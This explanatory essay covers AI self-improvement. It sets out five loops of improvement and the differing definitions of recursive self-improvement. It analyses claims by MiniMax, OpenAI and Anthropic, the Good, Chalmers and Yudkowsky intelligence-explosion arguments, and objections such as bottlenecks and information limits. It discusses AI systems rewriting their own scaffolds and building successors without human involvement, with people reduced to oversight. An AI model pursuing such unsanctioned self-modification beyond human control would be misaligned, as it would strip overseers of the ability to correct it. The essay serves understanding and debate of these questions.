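# AI systems that evaluate and improve their own reasoning: whether they become much more capable, and what that means for safety oversight

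## What it means for a model to improve its own reasoning

Self-improvement in AI is any process that uses an AI system's own output or judgement to make its later output better. The idea is nearly as old as the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", but for decades nobody had a system on which to try it. Now a chatbot can reread and correct its draft, a coding agent can rewrite the program that runs it, a developer can train a model on answers the model wrote, and AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on such methods. In their core sample, the number of papers grew from fewer than ten a quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. They rightly complain that the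 vocabulary ("self-refine", "self-reward", "self-evolve") doesn't distinguish between projects of very different ambition, since a statement that a model "improved itself" may describe a corrected sentence or a new model.

### The parts of the system

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Training starts by running the model over an enormous body of text and adjusting the weights to make the actual next words more probable. After training, the weights ordinarily stay fixed, so answering questions doesn't change the model. It carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless some other program stores the text and feeds it back in.

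Most current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give a final answer. Every word of the trace becomes input for the words after it, so the model can build on an intermediate result, or start again if it reaches a contradiction. A longer trace takes more computation. A model's thinking budget is the computation it uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it.

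Models learned to write long, useful reasoning traces largely through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model attempts a problem many times, each attempt is scored, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make text like that in the high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics and code, the score usually comes from an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits training with automatic checks for much of the past year's gain in coding and mathematics, and also asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to.

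The verifier is whatever does the scoring. It may be a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a person, another model or the model itself, and these vary widely in reliability. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs. A test suite misses any bug that its tests don't cover, and a model that grades essays can make errors that nobody notices for months. Chen and colleagues reserve "verifier" for checks that come with a guarantee and call a model acting as grader a "judge", but here "verifier" covers both.

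A model alone only produces text. To do anything else, it needs a scaffold, often called a "harness", which is the program that sends it instructions, runs the commands it writes, returns the results, stores notes and determines when to stop. A model working towards a goal inside such a program is an agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as the model's weights θ paired with the scaffold Σ, which holds prompts, memory, tools and control logic. In this notation, self-improvement changes the weights from θ<sub>t</sub> to θ<sub>t+1</sub>, or the scaffold from Σ<sub>t</sub> to Σ<sub>t+1</sub>. The paper describes changes to the weights as slower but more stable, and changes to the scaffold as faster and easier to undo.

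### Five loops

Distinguishing changes to the weights from changes to the scaffold is a good start, but it is too coarse for sorting claims about self-improvement. Adding a line to a notes file and rewriting the agent's whole control program both count as scaffold changes, while a single corrected answer and a brand-new model have no obvious place. Dividing self-improvement into five loops works better.

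The smallest loop improves a single answer. The system drafts, criticises the draft and revises it, or writes several candidates and picks one. Only the text of the answer changes. The model often judges its own answers, though a test suite or database query can check them where one is available. Each revision can build on the one before, but the model starts again from a first draft if it gets the same question in a new conversation. The gain carries over only if someone saves the revised answers and trains on them, which is a different loop.

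In the loop of stored notes and instructions, the system writes down a lesson, a worked case or a new rule for itself after a task, and the scaffold gives it to the model next time. Weights and code stay fixed, and the change lasts as long as the file does. Some systems check these changes loosely or not at all. The catalogue of methods in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) includes A-MEM, a memory system that turns each new memory into a structured note and uses it to revise the summaries of older, related notes, with no validation step. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes other systems that accept a rewrite because the model itself considers it useful or because one overall score went up. The paper's own system, Recuris, is stricter. It traces each failure to one of four memory components and patches only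 the components at fault. A patch must then repair the failed tasks without worsening results on a separate set of tasks not used in the repair. Better notes can lead to better work, which can produce better notes, but Recuris keeps both the model and the procedure for improving the notes fixed.

A system can also edit the program that runs it, including its tools, the order of its steps, and its rules for retrying. Each edit lasts until somebody reverts it, and is usually judged on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Because the program being revised may also be the one making the revisions, an edit can change the process that makes later edits, which note-keeping under a fixed procedure cannot do. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that tests its modifications to itself and keeps an archive of varied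 versions. Modified agents from the archive then take part in the next cycle.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) models how far a system could improve itself while its weights stay frozen. It describes the system as a pair (W, C), where W is the frozen weights and C is the changeable code. In each round, new patches come from H<sub>t</sub>(C), the set of changes within the system's reach. If that set never grows, quality levels off. If a rewrite of C enlarges it, for example by adding a tool that makes new kinds of patch possible, quality can jump even though the weights haven't changed. Quality still has a limit, because the paper assumes a best quality V*(W) that no scaffold built by that model can exceed. The growing set and the ceiling are the paper's assumptions rather than measurements, but they make it clear what one would have to measure.

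A model can also improve through changes to its weights. The model produces problems, solutions or grades, and a training run uses them to alter the model. One method in the same catalogue, ACE, trains a solver that writes programs together with an adversary that writes tests to break them, and the results of running the programs supply the training signal. Gains of this kind normally persist when every note is deleted and the model is moved to another scaffold. The altered model then generates the next batch of training material, including any mistakes it has learned. According to Chen and colleagues, the quality of the signal the system generates for itself limits these gains. Weight changes are not always permanent. Chen and colleagues also describe a borderline case, test-time training, in which the system adjusts its weights during a session and the adjustment lasts only until the session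 ends.

Finally, a model can help build its successor, a separate model with its own weights, by writing training code, running experiments, debugging the training run or proposing ideas. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes agents doing all of these things while people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This loop has the most potential for feedback, since a more capable model may do more of the research that produces the next one. It is also the loop in which the model's work is hardest to separate from everyone else's.

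### One term, several meanings

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) described a new coding model as the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". Researchers used early versions of the model to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns during training, and analyse how the new model's behaviour differed from that of older ones. Engineers used the model to adapt the scaffold (the program around the model), find bugs in how the scaffold presented text to the model, and manage computing capacity during the launch. This is work on a successor, with some work on the scaffold, and staff chose the tasks throughout. The word "itself" is loose, since an early version helped people finish a later one. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) said that headlines claiming Codex had built itself were overstated,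 and compared the listed tasks to what other enterprise software firms already did with such tools. That seems right, though it doesn't make the help unimportant.

A few days earlier, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* had used the term "recursive self-improvement" differently, for models that keep learning after release. Its example was Google DeepMind's interest in whether models can "continue to learn out in the wild after you finish training ...", as chief executive Demis Hassabis put it. Such learning would change a model's weights or stored notes and would not require a successor model. By September, the same outlet was using another definition. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, defined the term as a model's ability to "build better versions of itself without human guidance".

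The later meaning of "recursive self-improvement" is close to the one in Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, which probably did more than anything else to spread the phrase. Anthropic uses it to mean an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI wrote of "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems.

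The two companies may agree on the facts but define recursive self-improvement differently. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes a distinction drawn by Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's essay. In Clark's "maximalist" version, a system designs its successor alone. In his "prosaic" version, AI laboratories become more productive at a compounding rate. OpenAI's remark makes sense if it refers to the prosaic version, and Anthropic's denial makes sense if it refers to the maximalist one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written about the prosaic version a year earlier. Fortune (2025) noted that he meant researchers using AI to develop better AI, not yet a fully automated process. The AI Security Institute avoids this confusion by calling the growing delegation of research "AI R&D automation" and reserving "recursive self-improvement" for the point at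 which no human intervention is needed.

Researchers define self-improvement in still other ways. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires autonomy, meaning that the improvement loop runs without continuing human annotation or correction, and continuity, meaning that each round builds on earlier ones. It allows outside help from teacher models, verifiers and reward models (models trained to score answers), as long as the loop is automatic once it is running. A model that trains for weeks against a test suite written by people would therefore qualify, but GPT-5.3-Codex would not, because its makers directed the work. GPT-5.3-Codex does qualify under Chen and colleagues' looser definition, which requires only that a system help produce a better version of itself or its outputs, with some evaluator to define "better".

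However, Chen and colleagues are stricter than Anthropic about recursive self-improvement in one respect. They reserve "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also change the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed outside standard. An AI that built its successor unaided, but against tests that people had chosen and locked, would meet Anthropic's definition but arguably not theirs. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* defines recursive self-improvement by whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. Agents that rewrite their own code can already do that in a limited way. People who agree on every experiment can therefore still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement "has arrived", because they define it differently. The most useful definition is probably the middle one, improvement that also makes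 the system better at making the next improvement. Its extreme form is a system that builds its successor alone.

### "The model improved itself by 20%"

Suppose a company announces this because its model's score rose from 50 right answers out of 100 to 60, a relative gain of 20% and an absolute gain of 10 percentage points. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so a 10-point gap could easily be luck. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points, and the same gap would be hard to attribute to chance. Even then, the announcement could mean any of five things.

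| Loop | What the 20% would mean | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Revised answers are right more often than first drafts | Counts of wrong answers put right and right answers spoiled; a comparison that spends the same computation on fresh attempts |
| Notes and instructions | The system does better once it has stored some lessons | Tasks that did not give rise to the notes; a run with the notes deleted, in which the gain should vanish |
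| Surrounding program | The same model scores higher in a rewritten scaffold | Old and new scaffold with identical weights and equal computation, on tasks that had no say in which edits survived |
| Weights | The retrained model scores higher | Old and new weights in the same scaffold, on new problems, plus tests of skills outside the training to catch losses |
| Successor | The next model is 20% better, or arrived 20% sooner, because of the present model's work | A credible estimate of what the same staff and computing power would have achieved without that work |

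The successor reading is the hardest to support, since no company builds the same model twice, once with AI help and once without.

The Chinese developer MiniMax made a claim of this type in March 2026, when it announced its model M2.7. The company had M2.7 improve a model's programming performance within an internal scaffold for more than 100 rounds without human intervention. In each round, M2.7 analysed failures, planned a change, edited the scaffold code, ran the evaluations, compared the results and decided whether to keep the change or revert it. MiniMax reports a 30% improvement on internal evaluation sets. The useful changes it lists are better settings for how randomly the model picks its words, more specific working guidelines, and a check that stops the agent from getting stuck in loops. These are all changes to the program or the instructions, not to the model's weights. MiniMax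 says only that M2.7 improved "a model", so it is unclear whether M2.7 was working on itself.

The announcement does not say whether the 30% gain was measured on the same evaluations used to decide which changes to keep. If it was, the figure is too high. If all 100 changes had no real effect and each measured score carried a random error of 2 points, the best of the 100 would still look about 5 points better than the starting version, because the loop keeps whatever scored well. This probably cannot account for the whole 30% gain, but only testing on new tasks would show how much of the gain is real.

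### Four questions for any such claim

A claim that a model improved its own reasoning can be checked only if it specifies what changed: an answer, a note, a program, a set of weights or a new model. Each calls for a different comparison, as the table sets out. In MiniMax's case, the list of edits shows what changed more clearly than the word "self-evolution" in the announcement's title.

How far to trust a reported improvement depends partly on who or what measured it. Anthropic reports in an essay that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another instance of Claude decided which sessions counted as successes. The same essay reports a test in which Claude must make a small training program run faster, measured by a clock and a fixed set of correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times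 in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. This test is narrower, but its results are much easier to believe. An example from OpenAI is even more circular than Anthropic's coding figure. When a researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex was getting done per turn, the model itself devised the measures, ran them over the session logs and wrote the report. A model's grades can still be informative, but a sample of them has to be compared with human grades or hard checks, because a grader from the same family may share the blind spots of the system it grades.

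Evaluators can easily test whether an improvement in a model's reasoning lasts. They can start a new session, delete the model's notes, or run it in a plain scaffold, then check how much of the improvement remains. An improvement that disappears may still be useful to someone who needs only one correct answer, but it doesn't show that the model has become more capable.

Self-improvement compounds when each new version is also better at making further improvements. The direct test is to give the old and new versions the same fresh improvement task, with equal computation, and compare the gains. A rising performance curve is not enough evidence, because a fixed procedure could add 5 points a round for ten rounds without getting any better itself. Shrinking gains don't rule out compounding either, because the remaining problems may be harder. MiniMax reports no direct test of this kind for its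 hundred rounds, so they may have produced a better scaffold without making the system better at improving scaffolds.

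## The case that self-improvement compounds

The argument that machine self-improvement will compound does not depend on any particular technology. I. J. Good, who had worked on early computers with Alan Turing, made it in a single paragraph in 1965. Philosophers and AI theorists later filled in the steps he had left out. In 2026 Anthropic added a version based on its experience using AI models to help build their successors.

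### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than people and could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

As it stands, the argument has a gap, because a machine could be a better designer than any person and still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, closes the gap by starting from a machine that people designed. That machine can't be better than the best machine people can design. But it is a better designer than people, so it can design a machine better than their best, and therefore better than itself. The new machine is an even better designer, so the same reasoning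 applies to it.

Chalmers sets the argument out in three premises: people will build AI that matches human intelligence; soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human; and soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only if nothing, such as a war, a ban or a loss of interest, stops capable systems from using their abilities. Good wrongly expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, but this counts against his timing more than his argument, because the premises contain no such date.

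The last premise needs the most support. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever, since a hundred steps might be enough. Nor does intelligence have to be a single quantity. Any ability will do if having more of it makes a system at least proportionately better at building systems with that ability, and Chalmers suggests programming as a candidate. This narrower version suits present-day AI better than Good's, because skill at AI research is easier to define than intelligence. But it supports a weaker conclusion, because if research skill compounds, other abilities rise with it only as far as they depend on it.

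### Improving the ability to improve

Good did not say how strongly one machine's gains would carry over to the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this the central question. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits him with defining recursive self-improvement by growth in a system's ability to improve itself.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* uses an example about money to distinguish a one-time improvement from one that compounds. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a bond that pays $500 a year, and he spends the payments, so his income rises only once. If he reinvested them, each year's income would raise the next year's, and his wealth would grow exponentially. Yudkowsky likens the single bond to a self-optimising compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions and can make its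 own code faster. The compiler speeds itself up once and then gains nothing further.

Yudkowsky suggests finding out which kind of process is at work by adding to the stock from outside and seeing whether growth speeds up. His admitted guess was that if Intel's engineers had been given computers from ten years in the future, the next doubling in chip power would have taken perhaps seventeen months instead of eighteen. Computers helped engineers design better computers, but the feedback was weak. If the engineers were themselves programs running on the chips they designed, chips six doublings ahead would make them think and work 64 times faster, and the following generation would arrive correspondingly sooner. One commenter objected to the Intel figure on the grounds that chip designers depend heavily on simulation. The test is still a good one because it distinguishes between using a tool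 and being improved by it.

In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without producing accelerating growth. Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would not take off, since a loop with weak returns can stall. But according to a summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, also from 2008, if a process is good at developing other processes and someone applies it to itself, we should "either see it flatline, or FOOM", and steady progress at a human pace is very unlikely. So far, AI systems that help with AI research have produced neither result. That doesn't refute him, because people still supply much of the work in the loop, but it shows that a partly automated loop can stay between the two outcomes for some time.

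Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the question as one about returns on reinvestment. He borrowed the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. Below 1 a chain reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. He then set out three positions on k for AI:

- **Below 1, a "fizzle".** Most hard problems need exponentially more computing power for each further step in performance, so reinvested gains soon shrink to nothing.
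- **Slightly above 1, a "combustion".** The world economy, full of clever people reinvesting what they discover, has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and replacing some of them with machines need not change the pattern.
- **Well above 1, an "explosion".** Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed for the step before. And people made all their discoveries without being able to enlarge, speed up or redesign their brains, whereas an AI could spend its gains on exactly that.

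The last position is Yudkowsky's own. He concedes that the point about evolution is badly oversimplified, and it shows at most that better minds weren't exponentially hard for natural selection to find. The point about brains is stronger, because if people have kept progress going with fixed brains, the record of human progress doesn't include the feedback in dispute.

### The arithmetic of returns

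The disagreement is about how large each gain from self-improvement is relative to the one before. If the first round produces a gain of g and each later gain is r times the previous one, the gains are g, gr, gr² and so on. Everything after the first gain is r times the whole series, so the total S satisfies S = g + rS, which gives S = g/(1 − r) when r is below 1. When r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

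Suppose that the first round adds 10 points on some open-ended scale of ability.

| r | First four gains | Total after 10 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | just under 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3 | 65 | 100 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 | 260 | no limit |

Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points to a system's score, and each later round adds r times the previous gain. With r = 0.5, the total gain never exceeds 20 points, however many rounds are run. With r = 1.2, it passes 20 points in the second round. Different values of r produce much more similar gains in early rounds than in later ones. If the second round adds 9 points and r stays constant, the total gain never exceeds 100 points, but if the second round adds 10, the total grows without limit. A test with a random error of 2 points could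 not reliably distinguish those two second-round gains.

The case for compounding doesn't require r to stay above 1 forever, because a system can improve a great deal before it runs out of improvements. If r were 1.2 for ten rounds and then stayed at 0.5, the total gain would level off at about 311 points, compared with 20 if r were 0.5 from the start.

The value of r also depends on the scale used to measure capability. A system that starts at 100 and becomes 10% more capable each round gains 10 points, then 11, then 12.1, so r is 1.1. On a logarithmic scale, the same gains are equal steps, and r is exactly 1. Chalmers noticed this problem and answered that the scale has to match what people ordinarily mean by far greater intelligence. That is reasonable, but it means a value of r taken from one benchmark is weak evidence about whether self-improvement compounds.

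Time is also missing from r. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because the reaction depended on the small share of neutrons that emerge late. Yudkowsky notes that with the same k from prompt neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The equivalent for AI is the time a system needs to produce and test its next version. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that if this time has a minimum, capability cannot become infinite by any finite date, no matter how large the gains, because only finitely many rounds fit in before that date and each adds a finite amount. Reaching infinity by a finite date would require the rounds to shrink towards zero quickly enough. In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, for example, computer speed doubles after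 two years, then after one more year, then after six months and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Real training runs and chip factories can't keep halving their schedules, which rules out infinite capability by a finite date, but growth can still be faster than exponential.

Economists add two conditions to the simple arithmetic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts acceleration as self-sustaining only if AI can keep it going without growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. A laboratory that doubled its chips every round might see rising gains and wrongly credit them to its models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses "explosion" only for growth whose rate keeps rising. With r fixed at 1.2 and rounds of equal length, the total eventually grows by a steady 20% a round, which is compound growth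 but not an explosion by that definition.

### Anthropic's version

In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark accept that AI research has had a few great ideas, such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text. But such ideas arrive years apart. In between, researchers enlarge something, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Favaro and Clark argue that Anthropic's model, Claude, now excels at this kind of work, and they cite internal figures on how much more code the company's engineers produce. If most progress is incremental and models can do incremental work, then models can do most of the work that advances the field.

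Favaro and Clark give two reasons why self-improvement could compound even though people still choose the problems, decide which results to trust and recognise dead ends. The bolder one is that models may eventually acquire this judgement, or "research taste", just as they learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles. The more cautious one is that acceleration would compound even if models never acquired it, because each researcher would direct far more work than before.

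The cautious answer claims too much, because a team that becomes four times faster and stays there has made a one-time gain (one bond, in Yudkowsky's terms). For the gains to compound, each new model has to make the team faster again, but the work that people still do will increasingly limit further speedups (Amdahl's law). The bolder answer has no such ceiling, so the case for open-ended compounding depends on it. There is also a tension in the essay's account of research, which describes large-scale progress as "mostly a function of tools and resources". If that is right, cheap labour from models will help less than it seems to, unless the models also find ways to get more out of each chip.

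Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls, because good judgement does not come from larger training runs or because chips and electricity run short. They think this is unlikely, since none of the capabilities they measure has levelled off yet. In the second, models do most of the development while people set directions and check results, and laboratories keep getting more efficient. They think the evidence points to this future. In the third, models design and build their own successors, the speed of progress depends on available computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods, and people move into oversight. Only the third involves the self-improvement loop that Good described, and they say they don't know whether it would be safe.

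### Clark's forecast

A month before that essay appeared, Clark (2026) estimated in *Automating AI Research* that there was about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, would be able to train its own successor without human involvement. He put the chance at 30% for 2027. He did not expect it in 2026, though he thought a small model might demonstrate the full process within a year or two. He told Axios for *Behind the Curtain* that he meant a system that someone could tell to "make a better version of yourself" and then leave alone.

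Clark believes that models can already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. As evidence he cites rising scores on tests of coding, reproducing published research and tuning small models. He also cites the growing length of the tasks that models can finish, which the forecaster Ajeya Cotra thinks could reach about 100 hours by the end of 2026. He was less sure that models can produce original ideas. In May 2026 he judged that they could not yet invent radically new ones, and he gave this as his reason for not expecting full automation in 2027. He said that if full automation hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the present approach has some fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

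That makes his forecast unusually easy to check, but it is about autonomy. Even if Clark is right about 2028, the value of r will still be an open question, because a model could train a successor alone and produce one that is no better than human researchers would have built, or one that has more difficulty making the next improvement.

Others who expect the loop to close disagree about when. In a July interview for *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026), Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who co-founded Recursive Superintelligence to build self-improving AI, gave it about a 10% chance within two years and 50% within five. Clune had reason to sound optimistic, because his company had raised more than $650 million on the idea, but he was still much more cautious than Clark.

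### What each critic must deny

Chalmers thinks the proportionality thesis is the best target for opponents. They can grant that machines will out-design people and still hold that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. In his example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so the total gain levels off at about 21%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that AI research has already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. But opponents must also show that the difficulty rises faster than the machines' ability, because r can be above 1 even when each improvement is harder to find than the last.

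Critics who think progress depends on rare breakthroughs must deny that incremental work accounts for most of it. Critics who think models will never judge research well can accept that claim, but they must deny that research taste is a skill like the others. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, told Schlak that people still choose what the models should improve, and that models aren't good enough at evaluating their own results. An AI that can't tell whether its new version is better might stop improving after the first round. Yang is unsure whether models will ever overcome this, so his objection is firm for current systems but tentative for later ones.

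People who expect chips, electricity or slow experiments to limit the speed of progress can accept every claim about AI systems' skill, but they must deny that better design ability is enough to produce a better system. Others may accept that gains will keep growing and deny only that this will happen quickly. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily mean the next generation will take less time.

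Someone could also accept every premise and still expect no explosion, because people might choose to prevent one. Chalmers considered this kind of obstacle, where machines have the ability but something keeps them from using it, the most serious.

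## The case that self-improvement levels off

Self-improvement could level off for several unrelated reasons. A model that learns only from itself may run out of things to learn. A laboratory whose models learn well may still have to wait for experiments, chips or people. And if much of the progress so far came from people and companies, it is a poor guide to what models could do for themselves. Evidence about one reason often has no bearing on the others. For example, faster chips would ease a shortage of experiments, but they wouldn't give an isolated model any new information about the world.

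### No new facts from inside

A model that writes answers, grades them itself and trains on the ones it graded highest, with no outside input, can learn to favour its better answers. That may help a great deal. For example, if it solves a problem in three attempts out of ten and can reliably recognise a correct solution, choosing among ten attempts raises its success rate to about 97%. But the model could reason for a year about a coin tossed in another room and still name the right side only half the time, because nothing it has access to depends on how the coin landed.

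The general result is the data-processing inequality. Let M be some fact about the world, X everything the model has received, including its training data, and Y anything it computes from X. Then I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;X), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This means that processing X can lose information about M but can't add any. In the coin example, both sides of the inequality are zero.

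The theorem is undisputed, but it rules out less than it seems to. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which is itself sceptical about self-improvement in language models, points out that more computation can still give better access to what the inputs already contain. For example, the number 8,051 completely determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so someone who works them out gains no information in the theorem's sense, even though they couldn't have named the factors beforehand. The same is true of all mathematics, since theorems follow from axioms, and of a good deal of programming. A closed loop could in principle improve a model a great deal in such fields. According to *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), the dominant explanation of how models improve without outside feedback is that they contain "hidden knowledge"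 that is difficult to reach.

In practice, a closed loop can stall long before it has drawn every conclusion it could. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a method called R-Zero on a small language model for 15 rounds. A Questioner writes mathematics problems and earns the most reward when the Solver's answers agree about half the time, so that the problems are neither too easy nor too hard. The Solver then trains on its own most common answer, which the method treats as correct. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked at round 4 and was falling by round 9. Wang and colleagues also fitted another small language model to each round's text and measured how much harder the next round's text was to predict. That difference had reached zero by round 3, so the loop was producing little new text.

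This is one run of one small model, and the measure tracks novelty rather than truth, since new nonsense would also be hard to predict. The model also had not exhausted the mathematics that follows from what it knew. More likely, its questions had become repetitive and it was learning some wrong answers from its majority votes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that unchecked loops degrade than that they reach the limit set by information theory.

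People who expect compounding reply that the loop they have in mind isn't closed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that an AI agent working on AI can change something, test it and see whether progress speeds up. Each test supplies a fact that wasn't in the model. This answer is convincing for AI research, where experiments run on a computer, but weaker for biology and other fields where, as they acknowledge, feedback may be slower, noisier or more expensive. Chen and colleagues, who are sceptical of compounding, similarly conclude that open-ended improvement needs continued outside supplies, such as data, computing power or an environment to act in, unless someone finds an architectural ingredient that current systems lack. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, even an optimal reasoner would have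 to run experiments to gain knowledge. So the argument does limit a model that only thinks, but a laboratory's progress depends on how quickly and cheaply it can run experiments.

### Bottlenecks and harder ideas

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 days, which is only about 3.6 times faster. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

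| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If AI already makes 80% of the work ten times faster, another tenfold gain on those tasks raises the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8. Extending AI to 95% of the work, still at ten times the speed, raises it from 3.6 to 6.9. The overall speed-up will therefore level off if new models only get faster at what they can already do, and only taking over the remaining tasks gets past that limit. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) calls these remaining tasks weak links. He observes that computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

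Experiments are one bottleneck in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If there are already more promising ideas than chips to test them, a million automated researchers would mostly add to the backlog. Training runs can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress past 2028. *What Improves, Who Drives It* adds that checking whether a new version is better takes increasing resources.

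There can also be bottlenecks within the software. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Total computation can't fall by more than half, however much that process improves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts "growth spurts" in such cases, with progress speeding up while AI works through the part it is good at, then stalling on the other part. Progress also stalls when there is little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

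Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that such frictions will make progress look more like a straight line than an exponential. It argues that recursive self-improvement needs a closed loop, gains that grow from one model to the next, and no loss of efficiency. The essay accepts that models are becoming central to AI development, but expects adding agents and computing power to bring more waste and repetition.

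Amdahl's law is the most extreme version of this argument, because it assumes that fast work can never make up for slow work. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) instead lets the strength of the bottlenecks vary between fields, along with the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them. In AI research, careful thought may replace some experiments, and small experiments may predict the results of large ones, but it is unclear whether they do so well enough to overcome the bottlenecks. Chen and colleagues describe an analysis of four leading laboratories from 2014 to 2024 in which research labour could substitute for computing power in the basic model, but not in a version that accounted for the growing size of the largest training runs.

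Proponents also object that the share of work that AI can do isn't fixed. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the bottleneck from the remaining tasks, though they concede that nobody has good data on which tasks those will be. A limit can also be well above the current pace, since a laboratory that could speed up only fivefold would still do five years' research in one.

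This helps explain why forecasts differ so much. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) contrasts AI executives who expect a large effect on growth within decades or even years with economists whose papers suggest that output will be 4% higher by 2040. Coey attributes most of the gap to weak links. But the economists' figure is for the whole economy, much of which is physical work, and AI research could speed up well before the rest.

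Even if every task were automated, progress could slow because the remaining discoveries are harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) splits growth into the effective number of researchers and how much each contributes. Keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each contributes less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. The paper finds the same pattern across a wide range of industries. If AI research is similar, a better model adds research effort, but the next improvement also requires more of it.

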